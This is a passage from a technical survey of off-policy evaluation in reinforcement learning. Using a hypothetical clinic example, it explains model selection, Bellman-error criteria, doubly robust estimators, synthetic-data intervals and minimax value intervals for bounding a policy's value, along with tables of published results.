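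With the clinic's 1,000 records split in half, the expected squared difference is about 0.035 for the misspecified model and 0.003 for the complete one. Cief and colleagues recommend splitting the log in proportion to the variances of the two estimates, and they report that naive cross-validation fails without precautions like this. They found their method more accurate than earlier selection techniques in tests on nine real-world datasets.

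Their setting has only one decision per record, which keeps the importance weights manageable. With many decisions per record, the importance-sampling estimate may be too noisy to be useful. Using more random splits reduces the noise from splitting, but not the sampling error of the log.

### Weights, held-out data and irrelevant errors

Ordinary training error avoids the noisy importance weights but can hide almost all of the bias. Suppose the doctors gave the new treatment to 99% of mild and 1% of severe patients. The misspecified model would then predict recovery with probability 0.794 for everyone on the new treatment, and its bias for "new for all" would be +0.29. Among logged patients on that treatment, its log loss would be 0.509, against 0.500 for a perfect model. Importance weighting would widen this gap from less than 0.01 to 0.40. But half of the total weight would fall on severe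 patients who received the new treatment, each with a weight of 100, and a log of 1,000 records would contain only about five of them.

Training error also understates the error on new data, because the model was fitted to the same records. In a log of 20 patients with two severe cases on the new treatment, there is a 64% chance that neither recovered. If neither did, the complete model predicts a zero probability of recovery for such patients and has zero training loss on them, but its log loss becomes infinite when a later severe patient recovers on the new treatment. In larger logs, the gap between training loss and loss on new data is roughly the number of parameters divided by the number of records, according to the approximation behind Akaike's information criterion, a standard penalty for model complexity. With the clinic's four recovery probabilities and 100 records, the gap is about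 0.04, which is eight times the excess of 0.005 that would guarantee a bias below 0.05.

Hanna and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the importance-weighted error on a held-out part of the log, and using another method if the model predicts poorly there. Held-out data remove the optimistic bias of training error, but the estimate still has variance. For a perfect model at the clinic, the weighted log loss has a standard error of about 0.04 with 1,000 held-out records, and reducing it to 0.005 would take about 60,000 records.

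The paper's finite-sample version of the theorem adds an allowance from Hoeffding's inequality to the estimated log loss. With 1,000 records, weights of up to 5 and 95% confidence, that allowance is about 0.19 before the other constants. As printed, the allowance accounts for the largest weight but not for the size of the log loss. The log loss can exceed 1, so a rigorous allowance would have to be larger.

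When a trajectory has several decisions, its weight is the product of the weights for each decision, as in importance sampling. If the evaluation policy is deterministic, this weight drops to zero as soon as a logged action differs from the policy's. In the ten-visit clinic, only about one patient in a thousand received the new treatment at every visit. For continuous actions, such as a drug dose, an exact match may never occur. Hanna and colleagues recommend the model-based bootstrap for deterministic evaluation policies but note that weighted training error is then unavailable as a check.

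If the analyst has to estimate the behaviour policy, a poor estimate can make a biased model look unbiased. Suppose the analyst estimates a single treatment probability for everybody. Every patient on the new treatment then gets a weight of 2, and the weighted mean residual is 2 × 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.68) = 0. The check does not detect the bias because the outcome model and the estimated behaviour policy both leave out severity.

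Finally, a model can have a large prediction error that doesn't affect the value. Suppose the clinic's final state also records the day of discharge. Half the patients leave on a Friday and the rest are spread evenly over the other six days, but the model assigns all seven days equal probability. This adds about 0.36 to the divergence, more than the model's errors about recovery, but it doesn't change the value of any policy.

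Jiang's version of the simulation lemma, a standard result on model error, shows which errors matter. If the rewards are known,

V̂(π_e) − V(π_e) = γ/(1 − γ) · E[ Σ ( P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a) ) · V̂(s′) ],

where the expectation is over the discounted states and actions that the evaluation policy meets in the real environment, and V̂(s′) is the value that the model predicts from state s′ onwards. An error contributes only if it moves probability between next states with different predicted values. Discharge on a Friday and discharge on a Monday have the same value, so mistakes about the day cancel out.

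### Bellman error as a check on value functions

Fitted Q-evaluation predicts no next states that an analyst could compare with the log. The analyst can instead check whether the values are consistent from one step to the next. The true Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation: its value for a state and action equals the expected reward plus the discounted value at the next state. The Bellman error of a candidate Q is the difference between the two sides,

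ε(s, a) = Q(s, a) − E[ r + γ Q(s′, π_e) ],

where Q(s′, π_e) averages over the evaluation policy's actions. The temporal-difference error replaces the expectation with a single logged reward and next state.

Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, show why its square is a poor criterion:

average squared temporal-difference error = average squared Bellman error + average variance of r + γ Q(s′, π_e).

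The variance term is noise, as in log loss, but here it depends on the candidate value function. A candidate can therefore have a lower score because it assigns the next states values that are closer together than their true values.

For example, suppose a treatment has two stages. Half of the patients improve after the first stage and always recover after the second, while the others never recover. Without discounting, the true values are 0.5 at the start, 1 for patients who have improved and 0 for the others. These values have a squared error of 0.25 at the start, because each patient moves from 0.5 to either 1 or 0, and zero at the second stage. A wrong candidate with values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 has a squared error of 0.0625 at each stage, so its total is 0.125, lower than the true values' 0.25. Its estimate of the policy value happens to be correct. But if the log contained many additional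 second-stage records of improved patients, the function with the smallest squared error would give a policy value of up to 0.67.

Removing the variance term requires two independent next states from the same state and action, which logs of continuous measurements rarely contain. The alternative is to estimate the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with another regression. Lee, Tucker and colleagues object in *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the analyst must then choose a function class for that regression, which is another unsolved model selection problem.

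Even the exact Bellman error can mislead. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, write it in terms of the value error Δ, the candidate's value minus the true value:

ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ E[ Δ(s′, a′) ].

If a function overestimates every value by the same amount, most of the error cancels in the Bellman error. With γ = 0.99, overestimating every value by 100 gives a Bellman error of just 1. A function whose errors are randomly +1 or −1 has the same average absolute Bellman error. At this γ, when the average absolute Bellman error is 1, the average absolute value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. This is a serious weakness for lower bounds, because a consistent overestimate barely affects the Bellman error but is the kind of error most likely to make the bounds invalid.

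Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that the value error of a state and action equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average Bellman error over the states and actions that follow under the evaluation policy. This is the many-step counterpart of the weighted mean residual. Because the errors are not squared, they keep their signs, and the noise in temporal-difference errors averages out. But to estimate this average, the analyst needs data or weights that represent the evaluation policy's future states.

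If some of those states are missing from the log, the Bellman error on the log can be zero even when the value estimates are far off. Suppose all rewards are zero, so the true values are also zero, and the log contains only a transition from one state to another, with no record of what happens next. A function that assigns C to the first state and C/γ to the second satisfies the Bellman equation on the log, however large C is.

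Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on simulated robots without randomness, where the temporal-difference error equals the Bellman error. They compared fitted Q-evaluation with Bellman residual minimisation, which adjusts the values on both sides of the Bellman equation to reduce the squared error. They evaluated an expert policy using logs from noisier versions of it. The table shows results for the noisiest logs, with the Bellman error as a mean square and the value error as a fraction of the average true value.

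| Task | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 170 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 484 | 0.10 |

On every task, the method with the far smaller Bellman error had less accurate values. This comparison is extreme because one of the methods was trained to minimise Bellman error. But when Fujimoto and colleagues compared functions from the same algorithm on data from the evaluation policy, Bellman error and value error were strongly correlated.

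Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, also defend the Bellman error. They identify conditions under which it works well and report strong results with a more accurate estimator of it, including on Atari games. Their task was to choose the best of several policies, which is possible even if all the estimated values are too high by a similar amount. However, the same overestimation can push a lower bound above the policy's true value.

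### Recent tests of model selection

Two recent papers compare ways of choosing among candidate models or value functions for off-policy evaluation. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built their test from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They made 15 versions with different gravity and 15 with different amounts of noise, treated some of these as the real environment, and generated logs of 3,200 transitions. Each selection method had to choose the version, or the Q-function computed from it, that best predicted the values of other policies.

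Choosing the simulator whose sampled next states lay closest to the logged ones worked badly when the environment was noisy. If the distance is squared, this happens because the expected distance between two independent samples includes the variance of both, so a simulator with too little noise scores better than the true one.

The most reliable method was LSTD-Tournament. It multiplies each candidate's temporal-difference error by the values of every candidate in turn, averages each product over the log and penalises the largest average. For the true Q-function, all these averages tend to zero. The noise averages out because the method never squares the error. LSTD-Tournament usually beat even the methods with access to the full simulators, which Liu and colleagues had expected to do better.

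The theory behind LSTD-Tournament assumes that the true function is among the candidates. When Liu and colleagues removed the true environment from the list and moved the candidates further from it, the error grew by a similar amount for all methods. Most methods also improved with better data coverage, as a larger share of the data came from the evaluation policy.

Van der Laan and colleagues use the differences between candidates, rather than the candidates themselves, as multipliers. If one candidate is close to the truth, its difference from a wrong candidate is approximately the wrong candidate's error. At the clinic, the difference between the misspecified and complete models is exactly the misspecified model's error. Multiplying this difference by the prediction minus the outcome and averaging over the log gives 0.058, the misspecified model's squared error with the noise removed.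 The method also subtracts a penalty so that comparisons with very poor candidates don't dominate.

The guarantee allows for misspecification. With unlimited data, the error of the chosen function is at most the error of the best candidate plus a multiple of that candidate's Bellman error. The multiple depends on how well the log matches the evaluation policy, and there may be no guarantee if the mismatch is severe. A version with importance weights doesn't require the log to match well, but it does require accurate weights.

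The table shows the average absolute error in the policy value after selection. The Hopper columns use the original reward units. DeepOPE is a benchmark with four simulated robots, and its errors are fractions of the range between the lowest and highest reference policy values.

| Selection method | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | Hopper, smaller candidate sets | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise differences | 1.78 | 5.26 | 1.25 | 0.599 |
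| Pairwise differences, weighted | 2.31 | 5.25 | 1.61 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 1.36 | 0.597 |
| LSTD-Tournament, unnormalised | 2.46 | 6.50 | 1.89 | 0.587 |
| Squared temporal-difference error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 2.56 | 0.733 |

Squared temporal-difference error was the worst criterion in all four groups. The pairwise method without weights did best in two of the Hopper groups and nearly tied for best in the one with poor coverage. Weighting helped when about a tenth of the logged trajectories came from the evaluation policy, but had mixed results elsewhere. More accurate weights didn't always lead to more accurate estimates of the policy's value.

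On DeepOPE, even the best selector chose value functions that were wrong by almost 60% of the range on average, so the differences between the better methods hardly matter there. A selector can't do better than its best candidate, and if all the clinic's candidate models ignored severity, the selected model would too. The tests also measured absolute errors, which don't show whether the chosen functions tended to overestimate policy values, which would have made a lower bound invalid.

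## Correcting a wrong model with the logged outcomes

The weighted mean residual equals a model's bias with the sign reversed, so adding it to the model's estimate removes the bias. Statisticians call the result the doubly robust estimator. For one decision per patient it is

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ r̂(sᵢ, π_e) + ρᵢ · ( rᵢ − r̂(sᵢ, aᵢ) ) ],

where r̂(s, a) is the model's predicted reward and r̂(s, π_e) averages it over the evaluation policy's actions. At the clinic, the model that ignores severity predicts 0.68 for everybody under "new for all", and each patient then contributes one of five numbers.

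| Logged patient | Share of log | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Mild, new treatment, recovered | 0.32 | 1.08 |
| Mild, new treatment, did not recover | 0.08 | −0.17 |
| Severe, new treatment, recovered | 0.02 | 2.28 |
| Severe, new treatment, did not recover | 0.08 | −2.72 |

The average is 0.50, the true value. Correct weights turn an average over the logged treatments into an average under the evaluation policy, for both predictions and outcomes. So ρ · r̂(s, a) and r̂(s, π_e) have the same expected value and cancel in expectation. This leaves the expected weighted outcome, which is V(π_e).

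This holds however bad the predictions are, provided they don't depend on the outcomes used to correct them. A model that had memorised the log would have residuals of zero, so the correction would be zero too. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore fit the model on one part of the log and compute the residuals on another. Swapping the parts and averaging the two estimates lets them use all the data. Later papers call this cross-fitting.

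### A wrong model can loosen the bound

With one decision, the variance of a patient's contribution has three parts:

Var( V(s) ) + E[ ρ² · Var(r | s, a) ] + E[ Var( ρ · Δ(s, a) | s ) ].

Here V(s) is the true value from state s, and Δ(s, a) is the model's prediction minus the true expected reward. Only the last part depends on the model. For "new for all", the first two parts are 0.09 and 0.50, and the last part is 0.125 times the squared error for mild patients plus 2 times the squared error for severe ones. An error about severe patients adds sixteen times as much as an error of the same size about mild patients, because the doctors rarely give severe patients the new treatment.

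| Predicted recovery on the new treatment (mild, severe) | Variance from prediction errors | Variance per record | Typical 95% bound, 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Importance sampling alone (0, 0) | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Model that ignores severity (0.68, 0.68) | 0.46 | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| Best single number for this purpose (0.24, 0.24) | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

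Importance sampling is the special case of the corrected estimate in which the model predicts zero for everybody. For severe patients, whose true recovery rate is 0.2, zero is closer than the misspecified model's prediction of 0.68, so using that model makes the estimate noisier than importance sampling. The added noise is small, though, and without the correction the same model gave a typical lower bound of 0.57, which is above the true value.

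The last row shows that a model that leaves out severity can still reduce the variance. A prediction of 0.24 fits the logged outcomes badly, but it is nearly right where the weights are large. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a method by Farajtabar and colleagues that fits the model by minimising the variance of the corrected estimate instead of the usual prediction error.

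For "standard for all", the ordinary misspecified model reduces the variance per record from 2.08 to 0.91, so a typical bound exceeds current practice's value of 0.55 with about 980 records instead of 2,250. The correct model would need about 480. Without the correction, the misspecified model would not typically give such a bound with any number of records.

These bounds use the normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality gives exact bounds, because the contributions are independent once the model is fixed, but it uses only their range. That range is 5 for the correct model, the misspecified model and importance sampling alone, so the typical Hoeffding bound is −0.11 in all three cases.

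A wrong model can also make the normal approximation less conservative. With the misspecified model, the rare contributions of −2.72 give the distribution a long lower tail. A log with unusually few of them has a high average and a low standard deviation, which both raise the lower bound. With 100 records, a nominal 95% bound exceeds the true value in about 8% of logs, compared with about 2% for importance sampling. The rate approaches 5% as the log grows.

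### When the weights are estimated too

The name "doubly robust" comes from problems in which the analyst has to estimate both the outcomes and the behaviour policy. If π̂_b is the estimated behaviour policy, the bias is

E[ ( 1 − π_b(a | s) / π̂_b(a | s) ) · Δ(s, a) ],

with actions drawn from the evaluation policy. This is a product of two errors, so it disappears if either model is correct.

The error can be large if the outcome model and the model of the doctors' choices are both wrong. If both leave out severity, the average residual is zero, so the estimate for "new for all" stays at 0.68.

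The correction can do worse than importance sampling with the same wrong weights. If the analyst estimates that doctors give the new treatment to 70% of mild and 30% of severe patients, when the true rates are 80% and 20%, importance sampling converges to 0.52, while the doubly robust estimate with the misspecified outcome model converges to 0.59. The outcome model makes large prediction errors for severe patients, and the correction cancels them only if the weights are accurate.

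Flexible models of both parts can still give valid approximate bounds with cross-fitting. The usual condition is that the product of the two errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, which holds, for example, if each shrinks faster than n^(−1/4).

### Several decisions

Jiang and Li extend the estimator to many steps by applying the one-step correction backwards from the end of each trajectory. Let λₜ be the weight for the decision at step t alone. Starting from zero after the last step, the estimate is

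V_DR(t) = V̂(sₜ) + λₜ · ( rₜ + γ · V_DR(t + 1) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ),

where Q̂ and V̂ are the model's values under the evaluation policy.

For example, a patient might make two visits, each worth 1 if it ends in recovery. At the first visit, the case is mild, and the patient gets the new treatment and recovers. At the second, the case is severe and the new treatment fails. The model that ignores severity predicts 0.68 per visit, or 1.36 for both. The second visit has a weight of 5, so its corrected value is 0.68 + 5 × (0 − 0.68) = −2.72. The first has a weight of 1.25, so the patient's contribution is 1.36 + 1.25 × (1 − 2.72 − 1.36) = −2.49. If the doctor had chosen the standard treatment at the second visit, that visit would have a weight of zero and keep its prediction of 0.68, and the contribution would be 1.76.

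With correct weights, the estimate is again unbiased for any Q̂ fitted on separate data. But the variance at each step multiplies the variance from later steps by the mean squared weight, which no model can prevent. In the clinic with ten independent visits per patient, this is how many patients the analyst needs for a standard error of 0.05:

| Method | Patients |
|---|---|
| Per-decision importance sampling | 250,000 |
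| Doubly robust, model that ignores severity | 210,000 |
| Doubly robust, correct model | 99,000 |
| Correct model alone | 30 |

Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased estimator can improve on the third figure without stronger assumptions. If the analyst assumes only that observations and actions are discrete, so that each visit may depend on everything before it, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than the doubly robust one with a perfect Q̂. The model alone can go below this limit only because it assumes that earlier treatments don't affect later visits.

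In their experiments, the doubly robust estimator was more accurate than both ordinary and self-normalised importance sampling in all four mountain-car comparisons. Even a constant guess for Q̂ usually helped. In a sailing task with random winds, the self-normalised estimator did as well as the doubly robust one in two of the four comparisons.

An extension also subtracts the model's prediction for the next state, which removes some of the noise from random transitions. It was the most accurate estimator in every comparison on a simulator fitted to records of a charity's mailings, where the transition model was almost perfect and the reward model was poor. However, the extension is biased when the transition model is inaccurate, so a lower bound based on it could again be too high.

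### Bootstrapping the weighted version

The weighted doubly robust estimator, introduced by Thomas and Brunskill, divides the weights by their sum. In a one-step problem it is

(1/n) Σᵢ r̂(sᵢ, π_e) + Σᵢ ρᵢ ( rᵢ − r̂(sᵢ, aᵢ) ) / Σᵢ ρᵢ.

If the model makes the same prediction for everybody, as the misspecified clinic model does for "new for all", that prediction cancels exactly, leaving the self-normalised importance-sampling estimate. The variance per record is therefore about 0.78 instead of 1.05, and a typical bound with 100 records is 0.35. For "standard for all", the clinic needs about 690 records to show an improvement, compared with 980 for the unweighted version. In small logs, the self-normalised weights still bias the estimator towards the behaviour policy's value.

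Hanna and colleagues get a lower bound by applying the same bootstrap to this estimate as to the model-based one. The analyst can use an existing simulator as the model, refit a model to every resample, or fit one model to the full log and reuse it for every resample. Hanna and colleagues reused one model because refitting takes a lot of computation. Reusing one model ignores the uncertainty in its parameters, but with correct weights and a large log this uncertainty matters little, because changing the model's predictions barely changes the corrected average.

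The bootstrap estimates converge to the policy value even if the model class doesn't contain the true model. Consistent with this, the weighted doubly robust bound did not share the misspecified model's bias in CliffWorld.

### Simulations with a right and a wrong model

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* tests the correction in the one-step simulation where the misspecified model had a bias of −0.072. The evaluation policy treats only records whose two features add up to more than zero. The misspecified model omits the interaction between the treatment and one of the features, but the weights are always correct. The table gives results for 1,000 records.

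| Estimator | Bias, correct model | Root-mean-square error | Bias, misspecified model | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | −0.001 | 0.056 | −0.072 | 0.093 |
| Doubly robust | +0.003 | 0.065 | +0.002 | 0.076 |
| Importance sampling | +0.017 | 0.099 | +0.017 | 0.099 |

In this simulation, even the wrong model reduces the error of importance sampling. With only 20 repetitions, the doubly robust biases are uncertain by about 0.02, so their exact size means little. The −0.072 is much larger in magnitude than that uncertainty.

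A longer simulation in the same work also tests wrong weights. It covers home visits to families over 16 periods, with 500 logged trajectories and 500 repetitions.

| Estimator | Model | Weights | Bias | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | right | not used | +0.001 | 0.21 |
| Model alone | wrong | not used | +0.38 | 0.41 |
| Doubly robust | right | right | −0.03 | 0.76 |
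| Doubly robust | wrong | right | −0.02 | 0.78 |
| Doubly robust | right | wrong | +0.08 | 6.42 |
| Doubly robust | wrong | wrong | +1.71 | 7.86 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | not used | right | −0.06 | 1.14 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | not used | wrong | +79.1 | 86.7 |

When the outcome model and the weights are both wrong, the corrected estimate has more than four times the bias of the wrong outcome model alone. The bias stays near zero if only the weights are wrong, but the estimates vary so much that they are of little use.

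The wrong model alone has a lower root-mean-square error (0.41) than the doubly robust estimator with correct weights (0.78), but it would be a poor basis for a lower bound. Its bias is more than twice its standard error, so a nominal 95% lower bound from it would exceed the true value about 70% of the time. The same caution applies to Thomas and Brunskill's MAGIC, which accepts some bias in exchange for less variance. It blends the model's estimate with weighted doubly robust ones to minimise the estimated mean squared error.

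The doubly robust estimator's standard errors were accurate in an easier version with eight periods and 1,000 trajectories. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 94.5% of 1,000 repetitions and missed almost equally often on each side.

### Intervals from real and synthetic data

In *PERRY*, Mandyam and colleagues apply the same idea to generative models, which produce complete synthetic trajectories. Their procedure for the policy value, DR-PPI, has four steps:

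1. Fit a generative model to half of the log.
2. Simulate many trajectories under the evaluation policy and average their returns.
3. For each real trajectory in the other half, take its importance-weighted return and subtract the average return of synthetic trajectories with the same starting state. Add the average of these differences to the simulated value.
4. Swap the halves, average the two estimates and compute an interval from the normal approximation.

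The theory assumes a known behaviour policy that covers the evaluation policy's actions, bounded returns and weights, and a known distribution of starting states, though it can allow for estimating that distribution. Under these assumptions, the interval reaches its stated coverage as the numbers of real and synthetic trajectories grow, even if the generative model is misspecified. In practice, the method sometimes caps the largest weights at √n, and the proof doesn't account for the resulting bias.

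DR-PPI weights only the real return, not the difference between the real and synthetic returns. The synthetic average depends only on the starting state, so it can remove only the variance that the starting state explains. At the clinic, with known shares of mild and severe patients and many synthetic ones, the variance per record is 0.66 with the correct model and 0.75 with the model that ignores severity, the same as for importance sampling. Weighting the difference under the same conditions would give 0.50 with the correct model and 1.05 with the wrong one. DR-PPI therefore reduces variance less when the model is correct, but it also has lower variance with this wrong model.

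The other procedure, CP-Gen, builds an interval for the value from one starting state using conformal prediction, which bases intervals on the quantiles of past prediction errors. CP-Gen generates synthetic trajectories under the behaviour policy, pairs them with real ones from the same starting state and records the differences in return. It reweights these differences to represent the evaluation policy, then adds their 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles to the simulated value. Exact matches of state and difference are rare in continuous problems, so the method averages the weights of pairs within a chosen distance.

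The averaging requires the policies, the transitions and the weights to change smoothly. It also reduces the guaranteed coverage by an amount that grows very quickly with the number of state variables. With eight variables and distances of 0.1, one term in this reduction is about 3 × 10¹³/√n before constants, so the theorem gives no useful coverage guarantee for a log of realistic size.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the interval contains the policy value, because it covers most differences between individual returns and the policy value is an average. Suppose one patient in a hundred has a complication and a return of −100, all others have a return of 0, and the generative model never produces the complication. The 95% interval then contains only 0, while the true value is −1.

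The experiments used simulators of inventory control, sepsis treatment and the running robot HalfCheetah, plus hospital records of potassium treatment from the MIMIC-IV database. The coverage figures are for nominal 95% intervals over 50 repetitions (25 for HalfCheetah). The interval widths come from a single run.

| Domain | CP-Gen coverage | DR-PPI coverage | DR-PPI width | Width with bootstrapped importance sampling |
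|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 98% | 96% | 1,918 | 1,982 |
| Sepsis | 92% | 96% | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| HalfCheetah | 92% | 96% | 282 | 272 |
| MIMIC-IV | 94% | 98% | 1.19 | 1.09 |

Adding synthetic trajectories to the log without a correction gave very narrow importance-sampling intervals that missed the true value in all four domains. DR-PPI avoided this, but its intervals were narrower than those from importance sampling without synthetic data in only two domains. Mandyam and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in the other two to HalfCheetah's deterministic motion and to a poor generative model for MIMIC-IV. They suggest computing both intervals and using the narrower one. Because that choice depends on the data, the chosen interval can miss the true value more often than either interval would alone.

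Coverage also depended on how accurately the analyst knew the behaviour policy. In the inventory task, the true policy chose among 11 actions with equal probability, about 0.09 each. When the analyst's probabilities were wrong by 0.01 for ten of the actions, DR-PPI's coverage fell from 96% to 90%, and with errors of 0.03 it fell to 72%. CP-Gen's coverage fell from 98% to 84% with the smaller errors and to 80% with the larger ones. Small errors matter because 20 of these probabilities are multiplied together for each trajectory.

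### Where the correction fails

Long horizons are the main obstacle. In the home-visit simulation, the variance of the trajectory weights rose from 2.8 with four periods to 5.8 billion with 64. When this variance was estimated from 100,000 simulated trajectories, the estimate was lower for 64 periods than for 32, because the trajectories responsible for the variance were too rare to appear. With 64 periods and 500 trajectories, the doubly robust estimator's typical error was larger than the policy value. The weighted version reduced the error to about a fifth of the value, while the estimate from a correct model alone was off by less than 3%.

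A large log can also contain few records that inform the correction. A common measure of the effective number of records is (Σρ)² / Σρ², which is about 32 for 100 patients at the one-visit clinic under "new for all". With ten visits and whole-trajectory weights, 100,000 patients amount to roughly one effective record. Self-normalised estimates may not even exist. In a ten-step example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, they could not be computed for 21 of 40 simulated logs because no trajectory matched the evaluation policy throughout.

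In such logs, a doubly robust estimate relies on the model, which can be more dangerous than importance sampling. In the clinic's ten-patient logs without a severe case on the new treatment, importance sampling averages 0.44 for "new for all", but the doubly robust estimate with a prediction of 0.68 averages 0.75. The mild patients' positive residuals raise the doubly robust estimate, and there are no negative residuals from severe patients to lower it.

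If the doctors never give the new treatment to severe patients, more data don't help. Everybody who gets it has a mild case, so the model that ignores severity predicts 0.80 for all of them. Its residuals average zero, and the estimate stays at 0.80. As with the model alone, only the assumption that no severe patient recovers is sure to be safe, and it lowers the estimate to 0.40. If another assumption made the bound too high, neither the residuals nor the bootstrap would reveal the error.

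## Intervals computed over sets of value functions and weights

Doubly robust corrections multiply one weight per decision, which makes them impractical over long horizons. Newer methods use a single weight for each logged state and action, however late in the trajectory it occurs. These weights are unknown, so the analyst searches for them in a class of functions, as with the values, and either class can be misspecified. *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization* (Jiang and Huang, 2020) combines the two classes into an interval that contains the policy value if at least one of them is correctly specified.

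### Marginalised importance weights

Let μ(s, a) be the share of logged records with state s and action a. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of visits to the same pair under the evaluation policy, with later visits discounted:

d(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The marginalised importance weight is the ratio w(s, a) = d(s, a) / μ(s, a). The policy value is then a weighted average of single rewards, V(π_e) = E_μ[ w(s, a) · r ], with no product of ratios over decisions.

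At the clinic, these weights are still 1.25 and 5, even when each patient makes ten independent visits. About 30 patients are then enough for a standard error of 0.05, compared with about 250,000 for per-decision importance sampling. Both this reduction and the model's efficiency depend on the assumption that the recorded state contains everything about the past that matters.

The ten-visit clinic is unusually easy because treatment doesn't affect later severity, so the analyst can compute the weights from the treatment probabilities. If treatment affects later severity, the evaluation policy also changes how often each state occurs. The weights then depend on the unknown environment, so the analyst has to estimate them.

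### Two ways to be right

For a candidate weight function w and a candidate Q-function q, Jiang and Huang define

L(w, q) = q(s₀, π_e) + E_μ[ w(s, a) · ( r + γ q(s′, π_e) − q(s, a) ) ],

where s₀ is the starting state. (If the starting state is random, the first term is an average.) This is the value that q predicts plus a weighted average of its temporal-difference errors. With one decision, it is the expected value of the doubly robust estimate.

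If q is the true Q-function, L(w, q) equals V(π_e) for every w because, by the Bellman equation, the temporal-difference error averages zero for each state and action.

If w is the true weight function, L(w, q) equals V(π_e) for every q, because the weighted rewards add up to V(π_e) and the terms with q cancel. Along a trajectory, each step adds γᵗ⁺¹q for the next state and action and subtracts γᵗq for the current ones, so these terms sum to −q at the start, which cancels the first term of L.

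Suppose the value class contains the true Q-function. For any w, the policy value is then one of the numbers that L(w, q) takes as q ranges over the class, so it lies between the smallest and the largest. Since this holds for every w, the analyst can search the weight class for the highest lower end and the lowest upper end:

max over w of min over q of L(w, q) ≤ V(π_e) ≤ min over w of max over q of L(w, q).

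If the weight class contains the true weights instead, the same argument works with the roles exchanged:

max over q of min over w of L(w, q) ≤ V(π_e) ≤ min over q of max over w of L(w, q).

The interval is valid if the true function is a mixture of functions in the class, even if it is not in the class itself, because L changes linearly with each argument. If the class only comes close to the true function, the interval can miss the policy value, but only by a correspondingly small amount.

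The length depends on the other class. When the interval relies on the weights, its length is at most

2 · min over q of max over w of | E_μ[ w(s, a) · ( r + γ q(s′, π_e) − q(s, a) ) ] |,

which is twice the weighted Bellman error of the best available q. This limit is zero if the value class contains the true Q-function. Otherwise the length measures how badly the value class fits. An interval that relies on the values has a similar limit, which is zero if the weight class contains the true weights.

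### The two intervals are mirror images

A classical theorem of von Neumann says that for a function like L, the order of the minimum and the maximum doesn't matter if both classes are convex (they contain all mixtures of their members) and compact. The upper end of one interval is therefore the lower end of the other, and the analyst has only two numbers to compute:

minimax = min over w of max over q of L(w, q),
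maximin = max over w of min over q of L(w, q).

If the value class is right, the maximin is a lower bound on the policy value and the minimax is an upper bound. If the weight class is right, the two are reversed. The analyst can therefore take the smaller number as the lower bound without knowing which class is right.

If one of the classes is correctly specified, the order of the minimax and the maximin also shows which class is misspecified. The value class is misspecified if the minimax is below the maximin, and the weight class is misspecified if the minimax is above it. The two numbers are equal if both classes are correctly specified.

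Neural networks don't form convex classes, so the theorem applies to them only approximately. Without convexity, swapping the order of the search over value functions and weights generally gives a tighter interval but requires the true value function itself to be in the class. Jiang and Huang construct a case in which the class contains two functions whose average is the true value function, and the tighter interval is invalid.

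### The clinic's interval

Suppose the clinic's value functions ignore severity, so they predict the same recovery probability c for every patient on the new treatment. The weight class ranges from the severity-blind weight of 2 for everybody to the true weights of 1.25 for mild and 5 for severe patients. Its members are 2 − 0.75t for mild and 2 + 3t for severe patients, with t between 0 and 1. For "new for all",

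L = c + 0.4 · (2 − 0.75t) · (0.8 − c) + 0.1 · (2 + 3t) · (0.2 − c) = 0.68 − 0.18t.

The prediction c cancels, so L depends only on the weights and ranges over the interval [0.50, 0.68]. The interval's length, 0.18, equals the bias of the misspecified model, and the true value is at the lower end.

The outcome changes with the choice of classes:

| Value functions | Weights | Minimax | Maximin | Interval |
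|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore severity | From 2 to the true weights | 0.50 | 0.68 | [0.50, 0.68] |
| May depend on severity | Only 2 | 0.98 | 0.38 | [0.38, 0.98] |
| May depend on severity | From 2 to the true weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ignore severity | Only 2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

In the second row, the value class is right and the weights are wrong, which reverses the order of the two numbers. The interval is valid but wide, because a value function can assign mild and severe patients any probabilities from 0 to 1.

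In the last row, both classes are wrong and the interval shrinks to a single wrong number. An analyst would see the same perfect agreement as in the row above, where both classes are right. The interval's length measures one class's misspecification only if the other class is right.

With the classes in the first row, the interval for "standard for all" is [0.42, 0.60]. The value of current practice, 0.55, lies inside both intervals. A clinic relying on the lower bounds would therefore not switch to the new treatment, which is worse, but it couldn't conclude that the standard treatment is better.

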